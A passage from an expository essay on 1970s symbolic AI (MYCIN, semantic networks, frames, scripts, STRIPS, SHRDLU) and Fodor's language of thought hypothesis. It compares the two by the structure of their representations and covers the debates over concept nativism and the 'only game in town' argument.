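| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

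MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, so the result is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. It also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they relied on several broad drugs. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

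MYCIN's winning score was only 65%, partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the main limitation of their study. They also left open whether practising doctors would accept MYCIN and whether it would improve patient care. MYCIN had worked from summaries that people had prepared, so the test didn't show that it could work on a ward, where somebody must first notice signs such as a rash before they can be entered.

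### Semantic networks

MYCIN's rules are separate items, and the program finds the relevant ones when it needs them. In a semantic network, the connections between pieces of knowledge are part of the data structure itself. Each concept or individual is a node, and labelled links join the nodes. As Schubert (1976), in *Extending the Expressive Power of Semantic Networks*, notes, such networks generally avoid having two nodes for the same concept, so a program that has reached the node for whales can get from there to everything stored about them. A very small network might contain these links:

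```
MOBY-DICK  --is a-->     WHALE
WHALE      --is a-->     MAMMAL
WHALE      --habitat-->  SEA
MAMMAL     --habitat-->  LAND
MAMMAL     --breathes--> AIR
```

To find out what Moby Dick breathes, the program looks for a "breathes" link at MOBY-DICK. It finds none, so it follows the "is a" link to WHALE, finds none there either, and goes on to MAMMAL, where it finds AIR. This method, called inheritance, saves a lot of space because the network stores the fact about air once instead of once for every mammal. It also allows for exceptions. When the program looks for Moby Dick's habitat, it reaches SEA before LAND and stops at the first answer.

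A diagram like this can look clearer than it is. In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) asked what the links mean. A node with an "is a" link to WHALE and a "colour" link to WHITE could be a definition of the phrase "white whale", a claim that a white whale exists, or a description of a particular whale that the program already has under another name. The people who draw the network know which they intend, but the links, which are all the program has, don't record it.

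Even "is a" has more than one meaning in the small network above. Moby Dick is a member of the class of whales, while whales are a subclass of mammals. Suppose someone links MOBY-DICK to SPERM-WHALE and adds that the sperm whale is a species. A program that follows all "is a" links in the same way will conclude that Moby Dick is a species.

According to a summary by Davies (1998), Woods argued that existing methods were inadequate, and that a network should be able to contain a proposition without its being treated as true. To record that Ahab believes Moby Dick is evil, for example, the network has to contain the proposition that Moby Dick is evil, but the program must not treat that proposition as a fact about the whale. Schubert describes one solution, which is to give the whole proposition its own node, so that the program can attach an operator such as "knows that" to it.

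Woods's criticism led to better networks. Sowa's *Semantic Networks* traces description logics, a family of formal languages for defining concepts, back to Woods's proposals through Ronald Brachman's system KL-ONE. Woods later wrote in *Meaning and Links* that the same issues arise for database tables, object-oriented programs and frames.

### Frames and scripts

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Marvin Minsky objected that most theories in AI and psychology broke knowledge into pieces too small and unstructured to account for common sense. His alternative was the frame, a data structure for a typical situation such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the details that vary from case to case, and many slots have default values, which the program uses until more specific information replaces them. A frame can also include information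 about what is likely to happen next and what to do if it doesn't.

Suppose a program reads that Tom is going to Lucy's birthday party. It retrieves the birthday-party frame and makes a copy for this party. It puts Lucy in the slot for the birthday child and Tom in the slot for guests. The text doesn't mention food or presents, so those slots keep their defaults, "cake" and "toy". If the next sentence says Tom is in a toyshop, the program can infer that he is probably buying Lucy a present. If the text later says that Lucy's father served pizza instead of cake, "pizza" replaces "cake" and the rest of the frame stays the same. If the text describes guests dressed in black and someone giving a eulogy, the program needs a different frame.

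The program still has to choose a frame in the first place and decide how bad the fit must be before it tries another. Minsky was especially interested in systems of related frames, which could represent, for instance, the same room from different positions. Someone who walks across the room then doesn't have to work out from scratch what is in it. Most of the programmers who took up the idea concentrated on slots and defaults, which were easier to implement. Nebel's *Frame-Based Systems* mentions another weakness, that researchers had at first specified the meaning of frames and inheritance only operationally, so to find out what a slot meant, you had to look at what the program did with it. Woods had found much the same fault in networks.

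Frames for situations like a party need to represent the order of events as well as the objects. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed scripts for this. Their paper *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) introduced scripts to account for people's knowledge of everyday situations, and described SAM, a program that used them to process stories. Bower and colleagues (1979) describe script theory as a specific version of Minsky's frame theory, in which each person has learned hundreds of scripts for things like riding a bus or visiting the dentist.

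The standard example is the restaurant script. It has roles (customer, waitress, cook), props (table, menu, food, bill) and a usual sequence of events, in which the customer enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A short story might read, "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lobster. He paid the waitress and left." Most readers will say that John ate lobster, although the story doesn't mention eating.

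A script program gets the same answer as follows. The first sentence calls up the restaurant script, with John as the customer. The second matches the ordering event, so lobster goes in the slot for food. The third matches paying and leaving, which come later in the sequence. The program fills in the events between ordering and paying, including the customer eating the food, and so concludes that John ate the lobster.

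The script also explains why the story can mention "the waitress" without introducing her, since it supplies a waitress as soon as John enters the restaurant. In Winograd's sample conversation, by contrast, SHRDLU rejects the command "grasp the pyramid" because there are three pyramids on the table and nobody has singled one out. John Searle asked in 1980 whether a program that uses scripts to fill gaps in a story understands the story.

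Scripts help much less when events don't follow the usual course. If the kitchen catches fire after John orders, the script contains nothing about what people do in a fire. If John pays and leaves because the lobster never came, a program that fills in the usual events will wrongly infer that he ate it. To account for how people deal with situations they have never met before, Schank and Abelson proposed plans, which contain more general knowledge of how people achieve their goals.

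### Statements or procedures

In the 1970s researchers argued over whether to store knowledge as statements, which they called declarative knowledge, or as procedures. For example, "All whales are mammals" is a statement, and the corresponding procedure might be "to show that something is a mammal, try to show that it is a whale".

The statement is more versatile because a general reasoning program can use it to conclude both that Moby Dick is a mammal and that a shark, which isn't a mammal, isn't a whale. The procedure can draw only the first conclusion, but it includes advice on when to use the fact. Without such advice, a program with thousands of statements can spend most of its time drawing true but useless conclusions.

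Winograd favored procedures, and titled the original report on SHRDLU *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*. Winograd objected that rules in the style of logic or mathematics don't describe how to use them, so a program has to rely on some uniform method of deduction to apply them all. SHRDLU instead uses procedures, such as one for the word "and". When the parser reaches "and", it runs a small program that looks for another unit like the one just before. In "the giraffe ate the apples and peaches", it looks for another noun after "and" and finds "peaches".

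Goldstein and Papert generalized this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, arguing that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways rather than on a few uniform principles. Green's planner gave this claim some support. It used a general theorem prover for all its reasoning, so it searched for a plan and for proofs about each situation at the same time. Nilsson and Fikes blamed this for "gross inefficiency". STRIPS still described situations with logical formulas, but it used the theorem prover only for questions about one situation at a time and left the search for a plan to a separate procedure. It could gather three boxes in one place, a problem that Green's program had not solved.

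The case against storing knowledge in procedures is that a program may be unable to use that knowledge for any other purpose. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU answers that it doesn't know, because the scene contains no example. When told to stack up two pyramids, it tries and fails. Winograd explains that SHRDLU's abilities ultimately depend on its programs, which it cannot examine. If SHRDLU had stored a statement that nothing can stand on a pyramid, it could have answered the question at once.

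MYCIN's rules are much easier to reuse. The program uses the same rule to draw a conclusion and to explain it in English. When somebody adds a rule, MYCIN records which attribute the rule draws conclusions about and finds the rule whenever it needs that attribute, so nobody has to connect it to the other rules by hand. Still, the rules are not purely declarative. MYCIN checks a rule's conditions in order and stops when one fails, so the order affects which questions it asks. Shortliffe recommends putting the most commonly used conditions first to save work.

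SHRDLU's procedures were also more flexible than the whale example suggests. The short program for "a red block which supports a pyramid" can either search for such a block or test whether a particular block fits the description. In the sample conversation, the person defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU uses this definition to report that there are no steeples on the table, and then to build one. The choice between statements and procedures was therefore partly a matter of degree. *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (Wilks, 1974), a survey, compared language programs largely by how clear the two kinds of representation were.

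Minsky wanted frames to bring facts and procedures closer together. But Patrick Hayes, who favoured logic, argued that most of what frames offered was a new syntax for it. The translation is simple. If Lucy's party is PARTY1 and its food slot contains PIZZA, this becomes the formula food(PARTY1, PIZZA). The general frame becomes a set of statements about all birthday parties, for example that for every birthday party there is a child whose birthday it is:

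∀x (party(x) → ∃y birthday-child(x, y))

If this translation works for everything in a frame, logic can represent every fact that frames can. Frames may still make a program faster, because they keep related facts together and direct the program towards the inferences it is likely to need. On Hayes's view, though, they only change how the knowledge is organized and used.

Defaults are the hardest part to translate into logic. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when you add more. But the program that assumed there was cake at Lucy's party has to drop this conclusion when it reads about the pizza. The default "if nothing in memory indicates otherwise, the food is cake" is partly a statement about the program's memory, not just about parties. Nebel reports that researchers later used nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion,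 to give a precise meaning to inheritance with exceptions. For frames themselves, they used methods based on ordinary first-order logic, much as Hayes had proposed.

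## The language of thought hypothesis of 1975

Winograd, Minsky and Hayes disagreed about how a program should store its knowledge, but they all assumed it would store symbols. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that psychologists had made a similar assumption about people, usually without stating it, and that they were right. His hypothesis combines several claims, and many people have accepted some and rejected others.

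### Five claims

Suppose Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claims that make up Fodor's account of what happens in her head:

1. Beliefs and desires are relations to inner representations. Mary has a mental sentence which means that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, and she uses it as a belief, for example by drawing conclusions from it. If she only hoped there was juice, she would have the same sentence but use it differently.
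2. These representations are compositional. The mental word for juice means the same in this sentence as in "the juice is cold".
3. Some of them have logical structure, with counterparts of "and", "not", "if" and "all".
4. Thinking is computation over these representations, of the kind Turing described, in which a processor follows precise rules to change symbols in memory.
5. The computation is formal. Like the whale rule, it ignores what the sentences mean.

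Fodor held all five, though he stated some of them most clearly in later books. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Wilfrid Sellars accepted something like the first two in the 1970s but did not claim that the mind computes as a Turing machine does. Terence Horgan and John Tienson (1996) agree that thoughts are compositional representations and that the mind computes, but they think it computes as a neural network does. Others accept that the mind computes over symbols and deny only that this computation is purely formal. If Mary intends to go to the refrigerator and not the cupboard, the content of her intention seems to help explain where she goes, and these critics doubt that a process insensitive to meaning can account for this.

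An objection to one claim may therefore not apply to the others. If neuroscientists showed that the brain works nothing like a Turing machine, Fodor would be wrong, but Harman could still believe in mental sentences.

### The argument from psychology

Fodor's main argument for the hypothesis has three premises:

1. The only remotely plausible theories of perception, decision and learning treat them as computation.
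2. Computation needs a medium, a system of representations to work on.
3. In Fodor's words, "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all."

He concluded that we are "provisionally committed" to the medium.

The first example is a decision. Mary can get juice from the refrigerator or from a shop. She values a glass of juice at 10, and she rates the effort of getting it at 1 for the refrigerator and 6 for the shop. She is 90% sure there is juice in the refrigerator and certain there is some at the shop. The refrigerator is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to her and the shop 10 − 6 = 4, so she goes to the refrigerator. Mary need not do this sum consciously. But if something like it explains her choice, she has compared two outcomes, and one of them, the trip to the shop, never happens. An event that never happens can't influence her, so something in her head must have stood for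 it.

In perception, the light reaching the eye doesn't determine which object is there. A round plate seen at an angle and an oval plate seen face-on can cast the same image on the retina. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that the visual system unconsciously infers the most likely object from the image, and perceptual psychologists have built detailed mathematical models on this idea. Such an inference requires representations of both the image and the possible objects.

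Fodor's remaining example is concept learning. In a typical experiment, people see cards showing shapes and have to work out which ones are "daxes". A small blue circle is a dax, a large red square is a dax, and a large blue circle isn't. The first card rules out the hypothesis that daxes are the red things, and the second rules out the hypothesis that they are the small things. "Small or red" fits all three cards. To learn this, people have to represent the cards, the hypotheses and the fit between them.

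It is fairly easy to accept that computation needs a medium, but harder to show that the medium is a language, since maps and pictures are representations too. The best reason to think it is a language is that people can have thoughts like "small or red" or "if the refrigerator is empty, I'll go to the shop". A map can show that a café is on the corner, but there is no obvious way for it to show that the café has either closed or moved. Fodor allowed that mental images exist alongside Mentalese and interact with it, so he did not conclude that all thinking is in sentences.

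The examples also support the five claims unevenly. Vision and animal navigation may well use representations, but that doesn't show that beliefs are relations to mental sentences. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King, for example, defend symbolic computation mainly with evidence from animals and take no position on human belief. The case of Mary is closer to what Fodor needs, but the computational theory of such cases was much less developed than that of vision.

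The argument depends on the state of psychology in 1975, and it lost much of its force in the 1980s, when connectionists offered another kind of computational theory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defenders now tend to treat the language of thought as a working hypothesis and compare it with its rivals on each piece of evidence.

### Productivity

Fodor also argued from the number of thoughts people can have. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to that woman's daughter, and so on. Philosophers call this open-endedness productivity. A brain is finite, so it can't have a separate unstructured symbol for every such thought, but it could have a rule for building expressions. In LISP notation, if X is an expression for a person, then (DAUGHTER-OF X) is one too. With this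 rule, the two symbols JOHN and DAUGHTER-OF are enough to build (DAUGHTER-OF JOHN), (DAUGHTER-OF (DAUGHTER-OF JOHN)) and so on without end.

The obvious objection is that nobody has infinitely many thoughts, since people have finite lives and lose track of John's descendants long before they die. Fodor replied using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A calculator that adds by the school method of carrying digits has a procedure that works for numbers of any length, even though its display has room for only ten digits. Similarly, Fodor held that memory and lifespan limit the thoughts a person can have, although the system that produces them has no limit of its own.

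This reply assumes that people have such a procedure, which the argument was supposed to show. A sceptic can describe the same finite behaviour without mentioning infinity.

However, the argument works almost as well with a very large finite number of thoughts. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there are 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, thoughts of the form "the dog chases the cat". If you can also put one of 100 adjectives before each noun, there are a trillion, and learning them separately at one per second would take more than 30,000 years. People have new thoughts all the time. You have probably never wondered how many kilograms of fresh citrus Antarctic research stations receive each year, but you understood the question at once. So people must build thoughts from reusable parts in some way, whether or not there is a limit to how long a thought can be.

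Most of this evidence comes from language, so perhaps English is productive and thought only gets its structure from it. Some researchers have looked for productivity in animals instead. Baboons keep track of a social hierarchy of families and individuals, and can apparently add new members and ranks to it, but researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Fodor and Pylyshyn later relied heavily on systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Systematicity requires no assumption about infinity.

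### Who taught us Mentalese?

Fodor thought that children learn words by testing hypotheses. A child who hears "whale" might guess that it applies to whales, or to anything large in the sea, and check the guess against what people say later. The child needs a language in which to state the guess, and it can't be English, which the child is still learning. It could be Mentalese, but if the child learned Mentalese by testing hypotheses too, the child would have needed yet another language in which to state those, and so on forever.

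Fodor answered that nobody learns Mentalese. He compared it to a computer's machine language. A program written in LISP needs another program, such as a compiler, to translate it into instructions the machine can carry out. The machine doesn't need a compiler for its machine language, because engineers built its circuits to respond to those instructions directly. In the same way, learning English would involve learning to translate it into Mentalese, while the brain is built to use Mentalese. Fodor also pointed out that infants and animals think without speaking any public language, so a public language can't be the original medium of thought.

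Fodor held that people think in Mentalese without interpreting its sentences, much as a processor carries out an instruction without first looking up its meaning. This was his answer to a similar regress about understanding. If understanding "whale" means representing what it denotes, understanding the Mentalese word might seem to require a further representation, and then another.

The comparison stops the regress, since it describes a device that uses a language without having learned it. But it doesn't explain why the symbols of Mentalese mean what they do, which is a separate problem. A machine language can also have a fairly small set of instructions, from which programmers build everything else, whereas Fodor's argument seemed to require a very large stock of innate concepts.

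### Are carburetors innate?

The person who learned that daxes are small or red already had the concepts SMALL, RED and OR, or the hypothesis would never have come up. The evidence only showed which combination was correct. Someone learning a primitive concept, one that can't be defined in terms of others, would also need a hypothesis that expresses it. No combination of other concepts can do that, so the hypothesis has to contain the concept itself, which means the learner must already have it. If all concept learning is hypothesis testing, nobody can learn a primitive concept.

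Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that the problem also arises in theories that don't posit sentences in the head. A statistical learner can change the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses, but it can't use evidence to assign a probability to a hypothesis outside the original set. Training a neural network likewise selects among connection settings that were possible from the start.

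In 1975 Fodor used "innate" to mean unlearned. He didn't think babies can think about carburetors, and he agreed that most concepts require experience. But he thought experience could produce a concept without teaching it, much as a blow on the head might. He counted a process as learning only if the experience gave the learner evidence for what they came to think.

How much is innate then depends on how many concepts are primitive. BACHELOR seems to be made from UNMARRIED and MAN, so a person could learn it by combining them. If most concepts were like this, a small innate stock might be enough, and Fodor considered this solution in 1975. *50,000 Innate Concepts* explains that by 1981 he thought it hopeless because very few English words have definitions like that of "bachelor". CARBURETOR would then be primitive, and so innate. Fodor admitted in 1981 that he wasn't convinced himself. In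 2008 he argued that even complex concepts can't be learned, since a person who can entertain the hypothesis "green or triangular" already has that concept.

Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburetors. His objection is a good reason to suspect the conclusion, but it doesn't identify the faulty premise. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) tries to do that in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*. She accepts that most word-sized concepts have no definitions, but denies both that all learning is hypothesis testing and that new concepts must be logical combinations of old ones.

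One of Carey's examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates over 3,500 miles and steers by the stars. Nestlings watch the night sky and store the pattern of stars around its center of rotation. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky rotated around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. The birds have a mechanism that takes in the relevant information and produces a representation. They don't seem to arrive at it by considering several candidates and choosing between them.

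Carey grants that this representation is probably perceptual and not a concept, so she adds the case of a person who sees a kangaroo for the first time. The animal's complicated but regular shape prompts the person to form a new concept for whatever is the same kind of thing as that animal. This concept isn't a definition, since almost anything the person believes about kangaroos could turn out to be false. Carey argues that the person couldn't think about kangaroos as such before forming this concept.

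Fodor could say that the kangaroo merely triggered the concept, but the relation between the two isn't arbitrary, as it would be if a blow on the head had produced the concept. A person who sees a kangaroo gets a concept of kangaroos because the mechanism uses information about what is in front of them. Carey counts that as learning, while Fodor required a process of weighing evidence. Once the two sides agree on what happens, much of the remaining dispute is about the word "learning".

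Carey's harder case is how children learn number concepts. Children first recite "one, two, three" as a list of nearly meaningless words, then connect the first few words with small sets of objects, and then generalize from the pattern to larger numbers. Fodor and the philosopher Georges Rey objected that children could make this generalization only if they could already represent the numbers it leads to. Rey distinguished possessing a concept from being able to use it now, and held that children already possess number concepts. Carey replied that if possessing a concept means only that development could eventually produce it, then everyone possesses every concept they will ever have, and Rey's claim is empty. This is a strong reply, but she conceded that if infants turned out to have enough logic to construct arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that children gain new expressive power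 by learning numbers this way.

Rule and Piantadosi propose another way that learning could increase what a mind can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't form a thought that needs six. But if it learns to treat two groups of three symbols as single units, each with its own name, it can express the six-symbol thought with two names. Programmers do much the same when they name a long piece of LISP and then use the name. Fodor knew that such shortcuts help people with limited memories, but he was asking what a mind could express without those limits. Rule and Piantadosi answer that a mind able to carry out every possible computation has no expressive power left to gain, and that a theory of human learning should include human limits.

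Their argument assumes that concepts are themselves computations. A computer can run any program without having a symbol that refers to foxes, so if having the concept FOX depends on a connection with actual foxes, universal computing power does not already provide it. This objection does not affect the point about limited memory, at least for concepts that people build out of others.

### Dennett's chess program

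In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett recalled what the designer of a chess program had told him about a rival program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing stored in the program meant that it should get its queen out early. Dennett suspected that human beliefs are often no more directly connected to what is in the head.

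A program could behave this way if it rated positions higher when its pieces could reach more squares. The queen can't move at all at the start of a game, but it can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board. The program would therefore tend to bring the queen out, although its programmer wrote nothing about doing so.

Fodor replied in 1987 by distinguishing representations from the rules that govern what happens to them. The chess program has explicit representations of positions on the board, which it changes and compares. It never consults a rule about getting the queen out, so his theory doesn't require it to contain one. Nor does the theory require people to have a rule of logic in mind when they reason correctly. Not every rule could be explicit. If a thinker had to consult a represented rule before taking any step, it would need another rule to tell it how to apply that one,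 and it would never get started. The machinery must therefore carry out some steps without consulting a rule, as a computer's circuits do.

Fodor made a similar exception for beliefs that play no part in a person's thinking. Before reading this sentence, you presumably believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but you needn't have had a mental sentence about it. Fodor required an explicit representation only when a particular belief or desire causes something.

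The reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test, since a defender who can't find a mental sentence can always say that the supposed belief was really a rule built into the system. One way to tell a belief from a built-in rule is to see what else the thinker can do with the information. A person who believes that queens should come out early can recommend this to a friend, or give up the idea after reading a chess book. Dennett's program could do neither, and SHRDLU was equally limited in what it could do with its information about stacking pyramids.

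People have habits like this too. A chess player might bring the queen out early in every game and sincerely deny having such a policy. Fodor would have to say that the player has the habit but not the belief. An opponent who knows the player well might still say, "He thinks he should get his queen out early."

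## What the two share and where they part

Fodor answered Dennett by distinguishing the representations a thinker changes from the rules that govern the changes. Fodor and Pylyshyn later defined Classical architecture by one claim about a system's representations and another about its operations. Mentalese and symbolic AI both fit this definition, so it is a good starting point for comparing them.

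### Two machines

The claim about representations is that some are atomic, like WHALE, while others have constituents, like (IS MOBY-DICK WHALE). The content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its constituents and how they are arranged. The claim about operations is that they respond to this structure, taking any representation of a certain form and producing one of another form.

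Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the Classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The same operation gets A from A&B and C from C&D. It also gets "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", since the length of the parts makes no difference.

The other machine is a small network. One node is labeled "A&B" and another is labeled "A". When the first becomes active, a connection activates the second. This is also an inference from A&B to A, but inferring C from C&D requires separate nodes and a separate connection.

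The symbol A is literally part of the expression A&B on the Classical machine's tape, but the node labelled "A&B" has no part that means A. Its label does, but the label is only there for people reading the diagram. Relabelling the nodes doesn't change how activation flows, whereas changing the "and" on the tape to "or" stops the Classical machine from writing A.

Fodor and Pylyshyn mean all this literally. If the brain is Classical, some physical relation in it corresponds to the relation between an expression and its parts, and that physical structure causes the person's behavior. The parts needn't be next to each other, and in an ordinary computer they often aren't, but the system has to use the structure. A program that looked up the whole of (IS MOBY-DICK WHALE) in a table of ready-made answers would contain structured expressions without being Classical.

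The semantic networks of the 1970s consist of nodes and links, as connectionist networks do, but they are Classical because a program reads the labels on the links. If you relabel the link from WHALE to MAMMAL as "eats" instead of "is a", the program stops concluding that whales breathe air. In a connectionist diagram, a link means only that one node sends activation to another.

### Six properties of a language of thought

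Having structure isn't enough to make a representation language-like, since maps and pictures have structure too. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, a survey of evidence for the language of thought, therefore list six more specific properties:

- **Discrete constituents.** You can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest alone. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
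- **Role-filler independence.** "John" is the same word whether John loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it. When you move a tree symbol on a map, by contrast, you change what the symbol says about the tree's position.
- **Predicate–argument structure.** The system applies a predicate to something to make a representation that is true or false, as in "John smokes". The structure has to be in the representation itself. A single node that stands for John's smoking doesn't count.
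- **Logical operators.** There are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity.** The system can use its representations in inferences automatically, without the help of a natural language.
- **Abstract content.** A symbol can represent bottles without representing any particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't treat these as strict requirements. They expect the properties to cluster, so that finding some of them in a system makes the others more likely, and a system can be more or less language-like. They had human and animal minds in view, but the same tests give roughly these results for the programs of the 1970s:

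| | Discrete constituents | Role-filler independence | Predicate–argument structure | Logical operators | Inferential promiscuity | Abstract content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| STRIPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| MYCIN | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Semantic network | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
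| Frame | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Script | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

MYCIN is rated only "partly" for role-filler independence because its facts all have the same form, in which some organism has some value of some attribute. Any organism can fill the first place, but ROD appears only as a value. MYCIN doesn't need to represent pairs like "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it hardly tests whether a symbol stays the same when it changes roles.

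Woods argued that the links in a semantic network don't show whether a node is an assertion or only a description, which is the doubt given in the third column. Frames have a similar problem with defaults. If the food slot for Lucy's party contains "cake" because nobody has said otherwise, it isn't clear that this counts as an assertion about the food.

The systems differ most in their logical operators. STRIPS uses formulas of ordinary logic, so it has all the operators. SHRDLU can accept the statement that the person typing owns blocks that are not red, but it stores this as a new procedure, not as a formula containing NOT. MYCIN's rules contain "if" and "and", but it can't record that an organism is one of two species without giving each species its own degree of certainty. A simple frame can't represent that Lucy will serve either cake or pizza. Schubert and others did add logical operators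 to semantic networks, so the "no" for semantic networks applies to simple ones like the one about whales.

None of the systems is clearly inferentially promiscuous. STRIPS comes closest, since its theorem prover can use any formula in any proof, but its information about actions is in add and delete lists that are used only for planning. SHRDLU can't use its procedures for stacking to answer a question about stacking. The whale network draws conclusions only by inheritance. A person who knows that customers pay in restaurants can use this to follow a story, to remind a friend to bring money, or to guess why a man is washing dishes, while a script helps only with the story.

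The column for abstract content is the least informative. A programmer can type DISEASE into a list as easily as RED, and neither symbol comes with a shape or a colour. In a person, a concept with no sensory detail would be evidence against the theory that all concepts come from the senses, but a program's symbols lack sensory detail simply because the program has no senses. Similarly, any program that builds lists will have discrete constituents. The programs therefore resembled Mentalese more in how they stored information than in how freely they could use it.

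### The knowledge representation hypothesis

AI researchers seldom stated what they had in common with Fodor, but Brian Cantwell Smith did. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, an MIT doctoral thesis about programs that can reason about their own workings, describes an assumption that he thought most AI researchers had adopted and calls it the knowledge representation hypothesis. It says that any mechanical process that is intelligent will contain structures which meet two conditions:

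1. Outside observers naturally take the structures to represent, in the form of propositions, what the process knows.
2. Whatever observers take them to mean, the structures play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

Suppose a program gives sensible answers about where dinosaurs could have lived, and so seems to know that they were warm-blooded. On this hypothesis, some structure inside the program represents that fact and helps to cause the answers. The program responds only to the structure's form. Smith gives the example of a LISP interpreter, which adds 2 and 3 correctly even though nothing in it registers that these numerals stand for numbers.

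Smith's view is very close to the language of thought, and he even describes the hope of finding the "mechanical mentalese" in which people's beliefs are written. His two conditions also resemble two doctrines that Fodor (1980) had separated in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*. The representational theory of mind holds that beliefs and desires are relations to mental representations, and the computational theory of mind is about the processes that work on those representations. But Smith's first condition refers to what observers naturally take the structures to mean, whereas Fodor needed Mary's mental sentence to be about orange juice whether or not anyone was observing her.

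Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing requires representations of this kind, from a weak version, that one can build something that knows by using them. These correspond roughly to Newell and Simon's claims of necessity and sufficiency. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one too. He still worked under the hypothesis because he thought it deserved attention, and he considered it far less obvious than people generally believed.

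### The lack of a rival

Newell and Simon and Fodor also defended their views in part by pointing to the lack of good alternatives. Newell and Simon called the absence of specific competing hypotheses "negative evidence" for their own. They considered two theories from psychology: behaviourism, which explained what people do by their history of stimuli and rewards, and Gestalt theory, which emphasized how people perceive and reorganize whole patterns. They said that neither had shown its mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that neither was nearly as specific as a computer program. Fodor argued that a remotely plausible theory is better than none. Philosophers came to know this as the argument that the language of thought is "the only game in town".

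Newell and Simon had a fair point about behaviourism. They had a program that could at least attempt puzzles like DONALD + GERALD, and no behaviourist theory could be used to solve them, so their theory deserved more attention.

But the list of candidates was short. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who defend the language of thought, write that it "never really was" the only game in town. Edward Tolman had proposed in 1948 that animals find their way with mental maps, and Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published experiments on mentally rotating shapes in 1971. Maps and images have structure, but apparently not that of sentences. Fodor could answer that nobody had explained how a map or an image could express "if" or "or", so they were rival accounts of only part of the mind. Neural networks also existed, and Newell and Simon didn't discuss them alongside behaviourism and Gestalt theory.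 The networks of 1975 could do little, but a shortage of results after twenty years is weak evidence that an approach will never work.

Plate tectonics, one of Newell and Simon's own examples of a successful theory, counts against them here. Geologists had accepted it only in the previous decade. In 1940, a geologist who believed that the continents stay put could have correctly pointed out that nobody had a convincing mechanism for moving them, even though they were moving.

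Newell and Simon also complained that the rival theories were so vague that they could be reinterpreted as theories of information processing and absorbed into the symbol system hypothesis. This is a reasonable criticism of the rivals, but if a hypothesis can absorb its competitors so easily, the lack of competitors is weak evidence for it.

The argument works best as advice about what to study. Fodor claimed only a provisional commitment, and in 1975 the argument was good enough to support that. It gives much less support to the claim that anything intelligent must be a physical symbol system, because that claim covers every possible mind, not just the theories on offer. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues now defend the weaker claim that the language of thought is the "best" game in town.

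### Working programs and theories of minds

Most AI researchers had practical reasons for using representations. Smith recounts that early programs such as the General Problem Solver were general but not very effective, because much of the skill in solving a problem is specific to that kind of problem. Researchers then wrote procedures for particular skills, which worked well but only on the tasks they were written for. They turned to general representations of the objects and categories in a program's world to regain some flexibility without losing effectiveness.

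None of these reasons depends on how people think. MYCIN's prescriptions would have been just as good if no doctor had ever used an if-then rule. Fodor, however, needed evidence about how people think. A program that works well but does a task differently from people doesn't support his theory, though one that makes the same mistakes as people for the same reasons might. Newell and Simon wanted programs that solved problems and also explained human thinking, so they compared their programs with transcripts of people solving puzzles.

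Newell and Simon's theory was also more specific than Fodor's about how processing works. They argued that a symbol system with limited resources can do only a little in any short period, so for most purposes it can be regarded as doing one thing at a time. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a Classical system can carry out any number of operations at once, and it needs no central executive to decide what its other parts should do. They mention Carl Hewitt's Actors, a design in which separate units of a program send messages to each other. This design counts as Classical so long as the messages have constituents that affect what happens.

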